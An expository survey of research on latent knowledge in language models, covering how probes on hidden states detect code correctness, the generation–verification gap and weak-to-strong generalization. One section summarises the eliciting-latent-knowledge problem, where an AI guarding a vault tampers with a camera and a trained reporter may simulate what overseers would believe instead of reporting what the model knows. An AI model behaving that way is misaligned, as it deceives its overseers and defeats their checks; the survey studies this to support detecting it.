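# What pretrained language models know but do not output: internal representations of correctness

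## What does it mean to say that a model knows something it does not say?

In research on language models, latent knowledge is information about the right answer that researchers can recover from a model's internal states but that does not show in the model's answers. A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, and such models now write a good deal of the world's software. If their internal states also contain information about which programs are correct, it could help people choose among the programs, especially when the code is too long or intricate to check. Researchers have also used latent knowledge to explain the puzzling result that strong models can learn a task well from poor labels.

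### One programming task

Code offers unusually clear cases, because a test suite can usually settle whether a program is right. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, discuss a task from HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems. The program receives a list of whole numbers and must add up the odd numbers that stand at even positions. A language model wrote an attempt that fails. With other names for the function and its variables, it reads:

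```python
def add_up(numbers):
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[k] % 2 != 0:
            total += numbers[k]
    return total
```

The benchmark's own reference solution is correct. With its names changed as well, it reads:

```python
def add_up(numbers):
    return sum([n for pos, n in enumerate(numbers) if pos % 2 == 0 and n % 2 == 1])
```

Python counts positions from 0, so the even positions are 0, 2, 4 and so on. In the faulty program, `range(1, len(numbers), 2)` starts at position 1 and moves in steps of two, so the loop visits only odd positions. Given the list [3, 4, 5, 7], the correct program adds the 3 and the 5 and returns 8, while the faulty one skips the 4, adds the 7 and returns 7. Changing the 1 in `range` to a 0 would fix the faulty program.

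Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues scored both programs with CodeLlama 7B, an openly available code-writing model, and it gave the faulty program the higher probability. When they asked the model to state its confidence in each program, its stated confidence was not higher for the correct one either. But a direction in the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes before producing an output, did rank the correct program first, as Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*.

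The example illustrates the claim but cannot establish it. A coin flip would rank two programs correctly half the time, and across whole benchmarks the method picked the correct program out of four on 41 to 63 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. The two programs also differ in ways unrelated to the fault, including their variable names, how they test for oddness, and whether they use a loop with a running total or a single compact expression. A direction that responded to any of these differences could have produced the same ranking. The CodeLlama version in the study had also already been trained to follow instructions, whereas the explanation of learning from poor labels concerns pretrained models without such training.

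### Output probabilities, hidden states and AUC

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A pretrained model, also called a base model, has had only this training.

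These output probabilities also give a score for a whole program. Researchers feed the program to the model, note the probability of each token given the task and the tokens before it, and average the logarithms:

score = (1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)]

Here n is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token. Averaging keeps long programs from scoring lower merely because they are long. The score measures how expected the text is, not whether the program works. In the faulty program above, the mistake is a single character. Even if the model gives it a very low probability, that is one term in an average over several dozen tokens, and a familiar style can easily outweigh it.

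The model computes these probabilities by passing the input through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes one vector for each token position, called the hidden state. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then transforms each vector separately. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the prediction of the next token depends only on the vector at the last layer and the last position. A middle layer may therefore hold information that the model does not output, either because later layers drop it or because it has little bearing on which token comes next.

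A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states without changing the model. When the property is correctness, a linear method yields a correctness direction, which is a vector in the space of hidden states along which correct items tend to score higher than incorrect ones.

The usual measure of such a score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. With three correct programs and two incorrect ones, there are six pairs. If the correct program scores higher in five of them, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can have a perfect AUC and still have no obvious threshold for separating correct items from incorrect ones.

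The result also depends on which programs are compared. If the pool mixes programs from many tasks, a score that only tracks how easy each task is can reach a fairly high AUC, because easy tasks have more correct programs. Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) avoid this by comparing programs written for the same task. One of their measures is selection accuracy, the share of tasks on which the highest-scoring candidate in a fixed set is the correct one.

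### From writing code to judging it

The best-known argument that models hold such knowledge comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2024), which OpenAI researchers first released in 2023. The paper considers a future in which models produce, say, a million lines of complicated code and no human can reliably tell whether it does what the user wanted. To imitate that situation, the researchers trained strong pretrained models on labels from much weaker models. The strong models usually ended up better than their supervisors, although one would naively expect them to learn to copy the weak models, including their mistakes.

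Their explanation was that the strong model did not have to learn the task from the labels, because a model that can write complicated code "should intuitively also know" whether the code follows the user's instructions. The weak supervisor then only has to elicit this knowledge, that is, get the model to show it in its output.

They presented this as an intuition, using the word "intuitively", to motivate the experiments. The tasks were standard language-classification problems, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. None of them tests the question about code on its own, and the preference task, arguably the closest to it, gave the weakest results.

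Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A model that can generate good work of some kind can also judge work of that kind.
2. The judgement exists inside the model, as a pattern in its hidden states.
3. The model's ordinary output does not show the judgement.
4. A little supervision, or flawed supervision, is enough to bring it out.

Any one of them can be false while the rest are true.

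A model's ability to write code may be unrelated to its ability to judge it. A model might write good code by continuing familiar patterns, with no internal representation that distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones. Or it might recognise incorrect programs because its training text contained many bug reports, in which case probes would find a correctness signal that has nothing to do with the ability to write code. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues hold that the signal exists and is useful, but they do not know whether it reflects a grasp of the program's logic or surface patterns that tend to accompany correct code.

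A model can also have an ability even when a probe cannot find the information behind it. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a model that was competent at choosing between two actions, and tests whether a probe could recover, from the model's internal states, an intermediate point on the path the model had not chosen. The probe's accuracy on matched pairs was 0.020, while a predictor that used only seven features of the text and the model's final choice reached 0.195. This does not prove that the information was absent. A follow-up test found that the probe was insensitive to the labels it was supposed to tell apart, so the failure may be due to the probe as much as to the model.

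"Ordinary output" in the third premise covers the text a model writes, the probability it gives to text that someone else supplies, and its self-judgement, meaning its reply when asked whether its own answer is correct. Information missing from one may be present in another. In the odd-elements case, the researchers measured the probability and asked the model for a judgement, though not a self-judgement, because the failing HumanEval programs in their study came from three other models. Another way of asking might have revealed the information.

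Some evidence suggests that asking works well for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each case, and from each model's answers they inferred a single number for its apparent degree of belief. The probabilities that the models stated outright were fairly good measures of that number, especially in the most capable models. This finding weakens the third premise only partly, because Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from outputs alone and so could not detect knowledge that shows in no output.

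On the last premise, a November 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that flawed supervision must eventually stop working, because a strong enough student with enough weak labels will learn the supervisor's errors too. The post compares the case where such supervision works to a pupil learning from a textbook full of typos. The pupil considers only grammatical sentences, cannot make sense of the typos and so learns as if someone had corrected most of them. A pupil who could predict the typos would learn them as well.

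Evidence for one premise therefore gives little support to the others. A probe trained on accurate labels can show that a model's hidden states carry information about correctness, and a comparison with the model's output can show that the output lacks it. Neither result shows whether inaccurate labels would have been enough. A student trained on inaccurate labels might also succeed because it can't reproduce the errors, even if its hidden states don't encode whether each item is correct.

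### Decoded, used, believed

The sentence "CodeLlama knows which program is right" can express three claims. The weakest is that a probe can use the model's hidden states to tell correct programs from incorrect ones better than chance, on examples it was not trained on. This is a claim about what the hidden states contain. They may well also contain a program's length and layout, but that would not mean the model has a view about length.

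A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that its later computation and eventually its output depend on it. Probing alone cannot show this, so researchers have to intervene. This is convenient to do in language models because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, one can alter a hidden state at a chosen layer and observe how the output changes. If moving the state along the correctness direction did not change the model's choices, the probe would have found real information that the model does not use, at least for those choices.

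The less a model's output reflects a piece of information, the stronger the case that the knowledge is latent, but the weaker the case that the model uses it. In the odd-elements example, neither the probability nor the stated confidence tracked the information that the direction captured. That information may still have affected another output, such as the code the model would have written itself, but the example gives no evidence of that.

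The claim that the model believes the program is correct is stronger still, and the evidence needed to support it depends on what one thinks a belief is. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation that meets four requirements, each of which is a matter of degree. It should be accurate, at least where one can expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that the model does not mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, meaning that the same representation works across different subjects. And the model should use it. A correctness direction that works only on short Python functions might meet the accuracy requirement but would do badly on uniformity.

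On another view, interpretationism, a system has a belief if assuming that it is rational and has that belief predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder start from this view and test models without using their hidden states. For the most capable models, one inferred number per case was enough to reconstruct the answers to all 16 questions with AUCs above 0.90. They conclude that "belief" is a useful description of such models, at least in the settings they tried.

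The two approaches can disagree about the same model. In the odd-elements case, CodeLlama's output probabilities favour the incorrect program, so its behaviour gives no reason to attribute to it the belief that the correct program is correct. An interpretationist would need to see supporting behaviour under another prompt before attributing that belief. Someone who looks for internal representations could take the hidden-state direction as initial evidence, although a single direction whose function is unknown meets few of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. Much of the dispute over whether models "know more than they say" comes from this difference in approach, which more probing experiments would not resolve.

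*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that whatever beliefs language models have are far less stable than those of people or animals. A change in the surrounding text easily shifts them, and a model may treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's apparent beliefs also change as it reasons through a problem. Because a hidden state belongs to one token position under one prompt, finding information in it does not by itself show that the model knows that information.

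Most experiments on code address the decoding claim, which is also the safest reading of "latent knowledge". It is enough for some purposes. For example, a programmer choosing the best of ten candidate programs needs only a score that ranks them well, whether or not the model believes anything.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

For other purposes, people want the model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, named this problem and gave its standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show. Some sequences of actions would tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine whatever has happened to the diamond. To predict that picture accurately, the system must in some sense have worked out that the camera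 is no longer reliable, but the picture does not show this. The problem is to train the system to report such facts.

Christiano and colleagues explain why training the model on questions that people can answer with confidence may not make it answer harder ones honestly. The training could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the model itself has worked out, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers to the training questions, so nothing in the training favours the translator. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator fits the training data better.

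In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this worry and apply it to code. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A model trained on the labels may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. The difference appears only later, on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. If the feedback contains errors with a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will reproduce the evaluator's judgement, including the errors. "Fully capable" here means behaving optimally under every possible change of circumstances, which is a demanding condition. The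 strong models that Burns and colleagues trained outperformed their supervisors, so real training need not produce the result the theorem describes.

Burns et al. and Christiano et al. start from a similar picture of a system that has worked out more than it outputs, but they disagree about the fourth premise. Burns et al. think it is reasonable to hope that weak supervision will bring the knowledge out, while Christiano et al. regard that step as the unsolved problem.

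One response is to look inside the model instead of training it to answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), a later paper from the research group EleutherAI, describes the aim as finding patterns in a model's activations that point to the truth even when its output is false or misleading. The ambiguity about labels remains, because a probe trained on an engineer's verdicts may find the direction for "correct" or the direction for "an engineer would approve of this". Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues took their labels from test suites, which narrows the ambiguity to faults the tests miss.

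## Why would a model that can write code also know whether the code is right?

Burns and colleagues found it intuitive that a model able to write complicated code also knows whether the code does what the user wanted. People who can write code can usually judge it too, because they tend to recognise good work before they can produce it. A language model, however, learns to write code by predicting text. If it can also judge code, it must have learned to do so from that training or from later training.

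### What predicting text rewards

Pretraining text contains programs and a lot of writing about them. A log of test results may follow the code it refers to. On a question-and-answer site, a program often comes with an error message, a complaint about the output and, further down, a corrected version. In a code review, the reviewer quotes a few lines and then approves them or objects. In all these documents, the text after the code depends partly on whether the code works.

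Suppose a document contains the faulty `add_up` function, then a test that expects 8 for the list [3, 4, 5, 7], and then the result, either "passed" or "failed". Training penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If half the programs in such documents work, a model that can't distinguish them from the faulty ones does best by giving each result a probability of 0.5, for an average penalty of about 0.69. A model that always gives the right result a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of about 0.11. Training therefore favours parameters that compute, before the result appears, whether the program passes the test.

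When a model trains on text in which a program is followed by its test result, the prediction loss at the word "failed" also changes how the model processes the last line of the program, because later positions draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. The hidden state at the end of the program may therefore contain information about whether the program is correct, before any test appears.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, briefly make a similar argument, that a model which understands a function can more easily predict its next line. They offer this as a reason to expect internal representations of correctness, but do not test it. The closest test concerns factual statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied text in which true statements tend to appear with other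 true statements, and false ones with other false ones, so that the truth of one statement helps to predict the next. They trained a very small, single-layer model on such text. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, its hidden states began to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which lowered its prediction loss. Experiments with ordinary pretrained models supported the pattern.

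The more often later text depends on whether a program works, the more pretraining rewards a model for judging whether code is correct. Many source files come with no test results or comments on their correctness, so they provide little of this reward. A model can also sometimes predict the later text without analysing the program. For example, a program under the heading "Why doesn't this work?" is probably broken, so the model can predict the complaint that follows from the heading alone.

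Test logs in the training text record what a program did when it ran, but code reviews mention only the faults that reviewers noticed. Pretraining might therefore produce a representation of "people would complain about this code" instead of "this code is wrong". The same ambiguity arises when an engineer labels programs for a probe.

### Why the same training does not always produce correct code

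Pretraining teaches a model to predict likely text, which in some contexts is a faulty program. If several of a student's exercises in a document contain off-by-one errors, the next exercise probably will too. If someone asks on a forum why their function returns 7 instead of 8, the posted function probably returns 7. A model that represents the fault can predict that function more accurately by giving the correct version a lower probability.

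In the setting that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, a false statement also makes further false statements more likely, so representing truth helps a model predict how a false text continues. They worked with factual statements, so extending the result to programs is an inference, though a natural one.

This is a reason to expect hidden states to contain information about correctness that the output does not show. How much remains hidden should vary with the prompt. When the context resembles careful professional work, correct code is also likely code, so whatever the model represents about correctness should help it write correct code.

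### Program states and game boards

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether a model can learn what programs do from prediction alone. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, and limited it to five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training document gave a specification, made up of five starting grids and the five grids that result from running a program on them, followed by the program, which was 6 to 10 commands long. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 such documents. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new specifications.

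The documents never show the grid partway through a program. Jin and Rinard recorded the model's hidden states as it wrote and trained probes to predict the robot's position and direction at that point in the program, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Averaged over the three features, a linear probe was right 63.2 per cent of the time and their largest nonlinear probe 82.3 per cent. During the second half of training, probe accuracy rose in close correlation with the share of the model's programs that were correct.

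A probe could do this even if the model did not track the robot. The hidden states might contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might learn to carry them out. To check, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, so that in one version "turn right" moved the robot forward. They reran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new robot states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones. Instead, accuracy fell from 63.2 to 53.1 per cent for the linear probe and from 82.3 to 76.1 per cent for the largest one. The hidden states therefore held some information about the robot's state. But the largest probe still did fairly well with meanings the model had never encountered, which suggests that the probe was working out much of the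 robot's state itself.

The experiment supports one step of the argument. A model that tracks where the robot will end up could judge a program by comparing that position with the required one, but Jin and Rinard did not test whether the model does this. Every program in the training data met its specification, so training never rewarded the model for telling correct programs from incorrect ones. The programs also had no loops or conditions, so a fault like the one in `add_up` could not occur.

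In a similar, earlier experiment, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million computer-generated games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. A nonlinear probe predicted from the hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for a similar probe on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, although Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later read the board from the same model with a linear probe. Li and colleagues also altered the hidden states so that the probe predicted a different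 colour for one square, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

In Othello, the legality of every move depends on the board, so training rewards the model for tracking the board at every token. Whether a program is correct affects far fewer tokens in a typical document. The Othello result shows that learning to predict text can give a model a detailed representation of something the text never displays, but it is weaker evidence that models learn to represent correctness this way.

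### Matching responses to instructions

Ordinary pretrained models are much larger than these and learn from far messier text. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models already connect instructions with suitable responses. It measured how often a model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response written for another instruction, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, did so in 80.4 per cent of cases, and a version trained to follow instructions did so in 77.4 per cent. For OLMo-7B, another open model, the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 per cent.

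Pretrained models nevertheless follow instructions badly. In an automated comparison, the pretrained Llama model's answers beat those of the instruction-tuned version only 2.4 per cent of the time. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model ranks the right response above the wrong one but ranks other text, such as a further instruction, above both. They then trained it on 1,030 responses with the instructions removed. The win rate rose to 43.3 per cent, even though this training contained no information about which response belongs to which instruction.

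Burns and colleagues' argument depends on something like this, but the ranking test is easy. A recipe for tiramisu contains the word "tiramisu", so a model can often find the right response by matching topics. Choosing between two attempts at the same programming task is much harder, and in the `add_up` example CodeLlama gave the faulty program a higher probability. The ranking also appears in the model's output probabilities, so it isn't strictly latent.

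### Can models judge better than they write?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked four pretrained models to judge their own answers. The models came from the AI company Anthropic and ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions, did arithmetic, solved word problems and wrote programs for HumanEval, among other tasks. The researchers then showed it the task and its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

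When the prompt included a few worked examples, answers that the largest model rated more than 50 per cent likely to be correct were right far more often than its answers overall. This gap grew with model size, and Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at writing them. Without examples, the probabilities mostly stayed near 50 per cent. Models of every size were also better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when a smaller model had written them. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to recognise because they are the ones it finds plausible. Showing a model several of its other attempts helped it judge short answers but helped less with programs.

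Researchers now call the difference between a model's ability to judge and its ability to write the generation–verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it on pretrained models only, because later training could have distorted the results. Each model wrote 128 solutions to each of several thousand mathematics problems and scored every solution. The researchers kept the solutions with high scores and compared their accuracy with the accuracy of the full set. For a single problem:

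gap = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before filtering

relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy before filtering)

If 60 per cent of a model's solutions are right and filtering raises this to 70 per cent, the gap is 0.10. The relative gap is 0.25, because filtering has gained 10 of the 40 points between 60 per cent and perfect accuracy. The smallest models, and the early Llama-2 7B, had almost no positive gaps, even though they solved some of the problems. In larger models the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, as long as the model wrote out its reasons before giving a score.

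When Song and colleagues instead used the probability of the single word "Correct" as the score, some models with as many as 32 billion parameters showed no gain. Writing out reasons is additional computation, so a model that judges well after doing so can work out whether a solution is right, but its hidden states may not have contained that information when the solution ended.

The ability to judge can also exceed the ability to explain. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write answers, judge whether an answer had flaws and describe the flaws. They then used either the model's judgements or the severity of the flaws it described to choose the better of two answers. Both methods gave better answers than the average, unless the model could not do the task at all. Judgements worked better than descriptions for summarising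 texts and solving logic puzzles, but worse for addition and reading comprehension.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models have relevant knowledge they do not put into words. They also mention that, for the summaries, a model may instead recognise a particular human writer's style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. Their models were trained to judge, so the results do not show what pretraining alone provides, and none of the tasks involved code.

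*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues instead that a model trained to reproduce expert work may learn to produce it without the understanding a human expert would need. The paper compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, both at writing answers and at choosing the right one from a list. On 10 of them, at least one of the models beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing. Because the comparison is with people, this does not mean that the models were worse at choosing than at writing. In a summarisation task, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. That result is discouraging for code, because faulty programs are often subtly wrong. Both models are now several generations old.

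Some of the disagreement arises because "the gap" covers different abilities. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish between recognising a fact, checking the solution to a problem and appreciating good writing. When they trained open models on invented facts, the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new version and still confirmed both. Accepting a right answer is therefore poor evidence of knowledge unless the model also rejects wrong ones.

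Davidson and colleagues trace the gap for problem-solving to the theory of computation, in which many solutions, such as a completed sudoku, are easier to check than to find. This applies less well to programs. The quick way to check a program is to run it, but a model answering in one step cannot do that. It has to work out what the program would do, which may be as hard as writing it.

### A recent measurement for code

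In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models write programs and then judge their own work with a single "Yes" or "No". LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct programs the model accepts and the share of faulty programs it rejects, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

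| Model | Benchmark | Programs that pass the tests | Programs the model accepts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | LiveCodeBench | 55.3% | 58.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | BigCodeBench | 40.2% | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | LiveCodeBench | 80.4% | 44.6% | 62.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | BigCodeBench | 45.8% | 42.6% | 61.7% |

On LiveCodeBench, four out of five programs by gpt-oss passed the tests, but the figures imply that it accepted only about half of those as correct. Qwen3-Coder made the opposite mistake on BigCodeBench, accepting roughly two thirds of its faulty programs. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss wrote far more correct programs than Qwen3-Coder but was worse at judging whether its own were correct.

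Even these modest scores partly reflect the difficulty of the problems. Campos and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder on versions of the LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. The probability it gave to "Yes" had an AUC of about 0.76 across all programs, but only about 0.63 when they compared programs for the same problem. Much of what looked like judging programs was the model recognising problems on which it tends to fail. A model can recognise such problems before it writes any code. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions for Python tasks had an AUC of 0.69 after training on trivia questions only, and 0.88 when the training included such tasks.

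Campos and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering. Reasoning would have taken gpt-oss about 1,100 tokens per program, and skipping it lowered that model's accuracy somewhat. But the immediate answer is the relevant one for latent knowledge, and on this evidence, a model that can write a program can't necessarily judge it reliably without reasoning. When a model judges its own code poorly, its hidden states could still contain more information about correctness than its answer shows, but the poor judgement is not itself evidence that they do.

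### Does the ability come from pretraining?

Both models in that study had received further training after pretraining, as had the CodeLlama model in the `add_up` example. Silva and colleagues studied coding agents, also trained further, that edit real software over dozens of steps. Their probes predicted, with an AUC of up to 0.83, whether the current version of the software would pass its tests. Silva and colleagues expect both pretraining and later training to contribute to this. Later training often includes records of running programs, or feedback from compilers and test suites. In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs, a computer runs them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This rewards correctness directly, whereas pretraining rewards it only through its effect on the surrounding text.

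If a model was trained further after pretraining, a probe that finds a correctness signal in it cannot show which stage of training produced the signal, so it cannot settle Burns and colleagues' claim about pretrained models. They did probe pretrained models, but not for the correctness of code.

Behavioural studies of pretrained models give the explanation some support. Kadavath and colleagues found that these models can judge their own answers, including programs, and Song and colleagues found the same for mathematics in larger models. Instruction training did not improve results in Hewitt and colleagues' ranking test. Later training may change how a model expresses a judgement more than the judgement itself. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests of models further trained on human feedback, the probabilities given to multiple-choice answers looked badly miscalibrated, but one fixed rescaling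 largely corrected them. However, all of these results concern outputs, and most concern tasks other than code.

To test directly whether the correctness signal comes from later training, researchers could apply the same probe to a pretrained model and its further-trained version, using the same programs. If the signal were equally strong in both, later training could not be its source. The pretrained model's training text would also have to be known, because developers now often mix instructions and responses into pretraining text. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo in their experiments because its developers had not deliberately done this. They had no such assurance for Llama-2.

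## How is unstated knowledge read from a model's hidden states?

Most methods start with items whose answers the researchers already know. The researchers look for a direction in the hidden states that separates the right items from the wrong ones, then test it on items they did not use to find it. One method, contrast-consistent search, is an attempt to find such a direction without known answers.

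### From programs to scores

For code, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues went through these steps:

1. Collect items with known labels. They paired a correct solution to each programming task with an attempt that failed the tests.
2. Run the model on each item. It reads the task and the program but writes nothing.
3. Store the hidden state at a chosen token, for every layer.
4. Use some of the tasks to fit a direction at each layer.
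5. Use other tasks to choose the layer whose direction best separates correct programs from incorrect ones.
6. Fix the layer and the direction, and measure how well they work on a third group of tasks.

The fifth step needs its own tasks because some layers will do well by luck. If a model has 32 layers and researchers report whichever does best on the test tasks, there are 32 chances for a lucky score. Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) also report the best layer on the test tasks, but only as an upper bound.

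The choice of token matters because a hidden state can reflect only the text up to its position. In the faulty `add_up` function, the states before the 1 in `range` cannot contain information about the mistake. The last token's state can reflect the whole program. The alternative is to average the states of all the program's tokens.

The wording around the program also changes the hidden states. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues fitted their direction on prompts that contained only the task and the code, but scored new programs with a prompt that asked how correct the code was. Another kind of prompt tells the model to write a correct or an incorrect implementation, then shows it the matching program. Researchers can use that wording only for fitting, because the instruction reveals the label.

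### Three ways to find a direction

Logistic regression turns a hidden state h into a probability that the item is correct:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The product w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by the matching number in w. Fitting sets the weights w, which are the correctness direction, and the constant b to the values that minimise the average of −log(probability given to the true label).

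A hidden state usually has thousands of numbers, while HumanEval has only 164 tasks. A linear classifier, or probe, learns a weight for each number, so with this few examples it can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a strong penalty. They also split their data into five parts and tested a probe on each part after fitting it on the other four.

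The second method just subtracts one class average from the other:

v = (mean hidden state of correct items) − (mean hidden state of incorrect items)

score = v·h / |v|

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for correct programs and (1, 2) for incorrect ones. The direction is then their difference, (2, −1). A new program with the state (2, 0) scores 2×2 − 1×0 = 4, and one with the state (0, 2) scores 2×0 − 1×2 = −2. These scores are not divided by |v|, the length of the direction, because that would shrink them all by the same factor without changing their order.

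Suppose the program that scored 4 is correct and the one that scored −2 is incorrect. A second correct program has the state (2, 1) and scores 3, and a second incorrect one has the state (2, 0.5) and scores 3.5. There are four ways to pair a correct program with an incorrect one. The correct program scores higher in three of them (4 and −2, 4 and 3.5, 3 and −2) and lower in the fourth (3 and 3.5), so the AUC is 0.75.

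The third method comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, and Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues adapted it to code. It takes the difference between the two hidden states in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, which statisticians call the first principal component:

dᵢ = h(correct program i) − h(incorrect program i)

v = the vector of length 1 that makes the sum of [v·(dᵢ − d̄)]² as large as possible

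Here d̄ is the average difference. If every difference runs from incorrect to correct, subtracting d̄ removes what the second method measures. For functions such as honesty, Zou and colleagues reverse every other difference, which brings the average close to zero. The method also does not determine which end of the direction means "correct", so researchers use labelled examples to decide.

Each method can fail differently. Suppose the first number in the hidden state responds to correctness and the second to length. In every pair, the correct program's first number is 1 higher than the incorrect program's, while its second number is 5 higher in half the pairs and 5 lower in the other half. The mean difference is (1, 0), which measures only correctness, but the first principal component is (0, 1), which measures only length and ranks the programs no better than chance.

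But if the correct program is 5 higher on the second number in every pair, the mean difference becomes (1, 5), which mostly reflects length. Logistic regression does not solve this either, because both numbers now predict the labels. The penalty on large weights may even shift weight towards length, since the gap in length is wider. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, the principal component may lose a correctness signal that is not dominant, while the mean difference dilutes the signal with everything else that separates the classes. They could not rule out either risk in advance, so they tested both methods on code.

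### Controls

Testing a probe on new items shows whether it has memorised its training examples. But if programs for the same task appear in both the training and test data, the probe can still learn that attempts at that task usually fail. Holding out whole tasks prevents this. A harder test holds out a whole benchmark or a whole program structure. For example, researchers could train the probe on programs with loops and test it on recursive programs. A probe that fails such a test probably depends on the kind of code it was trained on.

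The choice of layer affects how well a probe works on unfamiliar data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that estimate how uncertain a model's output is, and found that probes on middle layers were consistently more robust than probes on the last layer. Training on two or four times as many examples improved results slightly on familiar data and less consistently on unfamiliar data.

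Another control shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure. The shuffled labels have no connection with the hidden states, so a probe that still beats the baseline on test data points to a flaw in the procedure, such as an overlap between training and test items. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this control for models trained on three artificial tasks. On one task, tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes reached at least 99.97 per cent. This control cannot detect a probe that reads length, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and the labels.

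Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. Nothing in language predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

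selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

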